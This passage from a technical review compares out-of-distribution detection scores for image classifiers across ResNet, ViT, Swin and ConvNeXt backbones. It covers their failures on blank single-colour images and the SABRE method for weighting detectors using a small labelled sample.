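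Pretraining on ImageNet-21K helped beyond its effect on accuracy. BiT-m, a pretrained convolutional network with an accuracy of about 82%, did not stand out with MSP, but with ViM it beat every network trained on ImageNet-1K alone. The kind of pretraining also mattered. Networks that started from CLIP, or from a method that trains on 300 million automatically labelled images, had some of the highest accuracies in the study but detected out-of-distribution inputs surprisingly poorly.

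Calibration is no better a guide to AUROC. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Among the 56 ResNet-50s, this error has a rank correlation of −0.17 with AUROC, and nearly all of that correlation comes from the adversarially trained networks.

### Results across architectures

Zhang and colleagues suspected that developers had implicitly tuned their scores to convolutional networks, which would explain why vision transformers often detect outliers less well despite their higher accuracy. Krumpl and colleagues checked their own findings on four ViT-B/16 transformers, again trained only on ImageNet-1K. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection. KNN, relative Mahalanobis and GRAM still performed fairly well, but the scores that reshape features got much worse.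 Four networks of one type are too few for the variance analysis that Krumpl and colleagues ran on the ResNets.

Gursoy and Mansard compare scores in more detail on two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and RegNet) and two transformers (ViT-B/16 and Swin-T). The table shows AUROC on ImageNet-1K for seven of the 15 existing scores they tested. Each value is the average of the near-OOD and far-OOD means.

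| Score | ResNet-50 | RegNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.63% | 87.13% | 79.78% | 81.53% |
| Energy | 82.68% | 92.09% | 70.70% | 77.27% |
| SCALE | 88.94% | 91.08% | 66.97% | 70.66% |
| ReAct | 85.52% | 83.62% | 77.48% | 81.93% |
| KNN | 80.64% | 90.33% | 82.46% | 80.49% |
| ViM | 82.38% | 90.24% | 84.93% | 84.22% |
| GEN | 83.31% | 92.83% | 83.82% | 84.97% |

SCALE ranks first of the seven scores on ResNet-50 and last on both transformers. It leads plain MSP by more than 8 points on ResNet-50 but trails it by almost 13 on ViT-B/16. Energy also trails MSP on both transformers. GEN never ranks below third in the table, and its lowest result, 83.31%, is higher than the lowest result of any other score. Some results outside the table are worse. ASH drops to 52.38% on ViT-B/16, GradNorm to 56.86% on RegNet and DICE to 54.46% on Swin-T, all close to chance.

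The paper promotes a new detector, TriScore, which combines the energy with two measures of how easily a prediction changes, so its authors have a motive to show that existing scores collapse on some backbones. But TriScore is only average on these ordinary outliers. Its mean AUROC over the four backbones is 82.67%, and seven of the 15 existing scores do better. The best, at 87.12%, is CADRef, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average of its predicted class. The comparison among the older scores is therefore unlikely to favour TriScore.

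The argument for TriScore depends on another test, which uses images altered to fool the classifier. TriScore has the highest mean AUROC on all four backbones in that test, but it leads the runner-up by only 0.5 to 1.7 points. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge that an attacker who targets TriScore can defeat it.

The choice of competing methods is a more serious limitation. Neither version of Mahalanobis is among the 15, although Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Mahalanobis with a pretrained vision transformer was the best combination on NINCO. A reader who saw only the four-backbone comparison could miss a strong choice for transformers. Each architecture is also represented by a single network with its own training recipe, so the table can't separate the effect of the transformer architecture from the effect of training.

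### Failures on blank images

Some combinations of score and network that do well on photographs fail on images that no one would mistake for a photograph. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran their 17 unit tests on 26 networks, and ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several tests on at least 21 of them. The table gives the share of images accepted as in-distribution for three of those networks.

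| Network | Score | Black | White | Grey | Random single colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ViM | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0.5% |
| ViT, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet-1K only | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | ViM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.5% |
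| ConvNeXt, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | Mahalanobis | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.8% |

MSP and a score based on the angle between an image's features and the class averages both rejected all of these images on all three networks. The angle-based score failed several unit tests on only seven of the 26 networks.

The Mahalanobis score passes on the transformer but fails on both ConvNeXt models, which are convolutional networks. Pretraining fixes the results on coloured images but not on black, white or grey ones.

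A score can keep its rank on one kind of outlier across many networks and still be unreliable on another kind. Relative Mahalanobis gave good results on NINCO's photographs with every network, and Krumpl and colleagues name it among the steadier choices, but it is also one of the three scores that failed unit tests on most of the 26 networks.

### Choosing a score for one network

A user with a standard ResNet-50 can choose a top-ranked score from a benchmark table with some confidence, because the benchmark used that network. For other networks, Krumpl and colleagues recommend testing several scores on the network itself or choosing ones that rely on feature distances or statistics, such as KNN, GRAM and relative Mahalanobis. GEN is also a reasonable candidate because its performance hardly declined with the improved training recipes and stayed near the top on all four backbones in the later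 comparison.

Some tests take little effort, such as checking whether a detector accepts black, white and grey images. If the user can still choose the network, it makes sense to choose it together with the score. For example, the TorchVision 2 recipe produces an accurate ResNet-50 that works poorly with ReAct.

In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) studied how few labelled examples are enough for testing on realistic outliers, and how many scores a system needs to compute for each image. They used a pool of nine detectors on frozen CLIP-type networks and varied the subject of the images, not the training recipe. On CLIP, MCM reached an AUROC of 97.7% with everyday photographs as ID and iNaturalist as the outliers, but 31.2% on microscope images of colon tissue, with some tissue types as ID and others as outliers. Mahalanobis reached 79.6% on the tissue images.

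Their system, SABRE, measures each detector's AUROC $A$ on a small labelled sample from the new setting and gives the detector a weight of $\max(0,\,2A-1)$. A detector with an AUROC of 80% gets a weight of 0.6, and one at or below 50% gets a weight of 0. For each test image, language models then choose up to three detectors to run, and the system averages the detectors' scores using these weights. The results below are for the colon tissue.

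| Method | AUROC | Detectors run per image |
|---|---|---|
| All nine, equal weights | 68.6% | 9.0 |
| All nine, measured weights | 78.7% | 9.0 |
| Random choice, measured weights | 76.6% | 2.3 |
| Choice by language models (SABRE) | 76.3% | 2.6 |
| Best single detector, known in hindsight | 79.9% | 1.0 |

The language models did no better than random choice. The gain came from the weights, and so from the labelled sample, as Wisell and Sekeh conclude. Their table leaves out the simplest alternative, running only the detector with the best AUROC on the labelled sample. That would need one detector per image and might well match SABRE.

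The default sample had 150 images, half of them outliers. Samples of 50 to 250 images gave AUROCs between 72.0% and 78.1%, with no steady improvement as the sample grew. By a rough calculation, an AUROC of about 80% has a standard error of about 3.6 points with 75 ID images and 75 outliers, and about 6.3 points with 25 of each. Even the smaller sample is enough to identify a detector with an AUROC near 30%, but neither can reliably rank Mahalanobis against the four similar detectors in the pool, whose AUROCs on the tissue images lie between 75.1% and 78.8%.

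The labelled outliers also came from the same three tissue types as the test outliers. Lee and Kang's experiments with held-out datasets suggest that this overlap can make a fitted detector look better than it would be on outliers from a new source. A laboratory that knows which stray tissue to expect can use SABRE's result directly. Other laboratories should take labelled outliers from several sources and check that the chosen score also works on a source not used to choose it.
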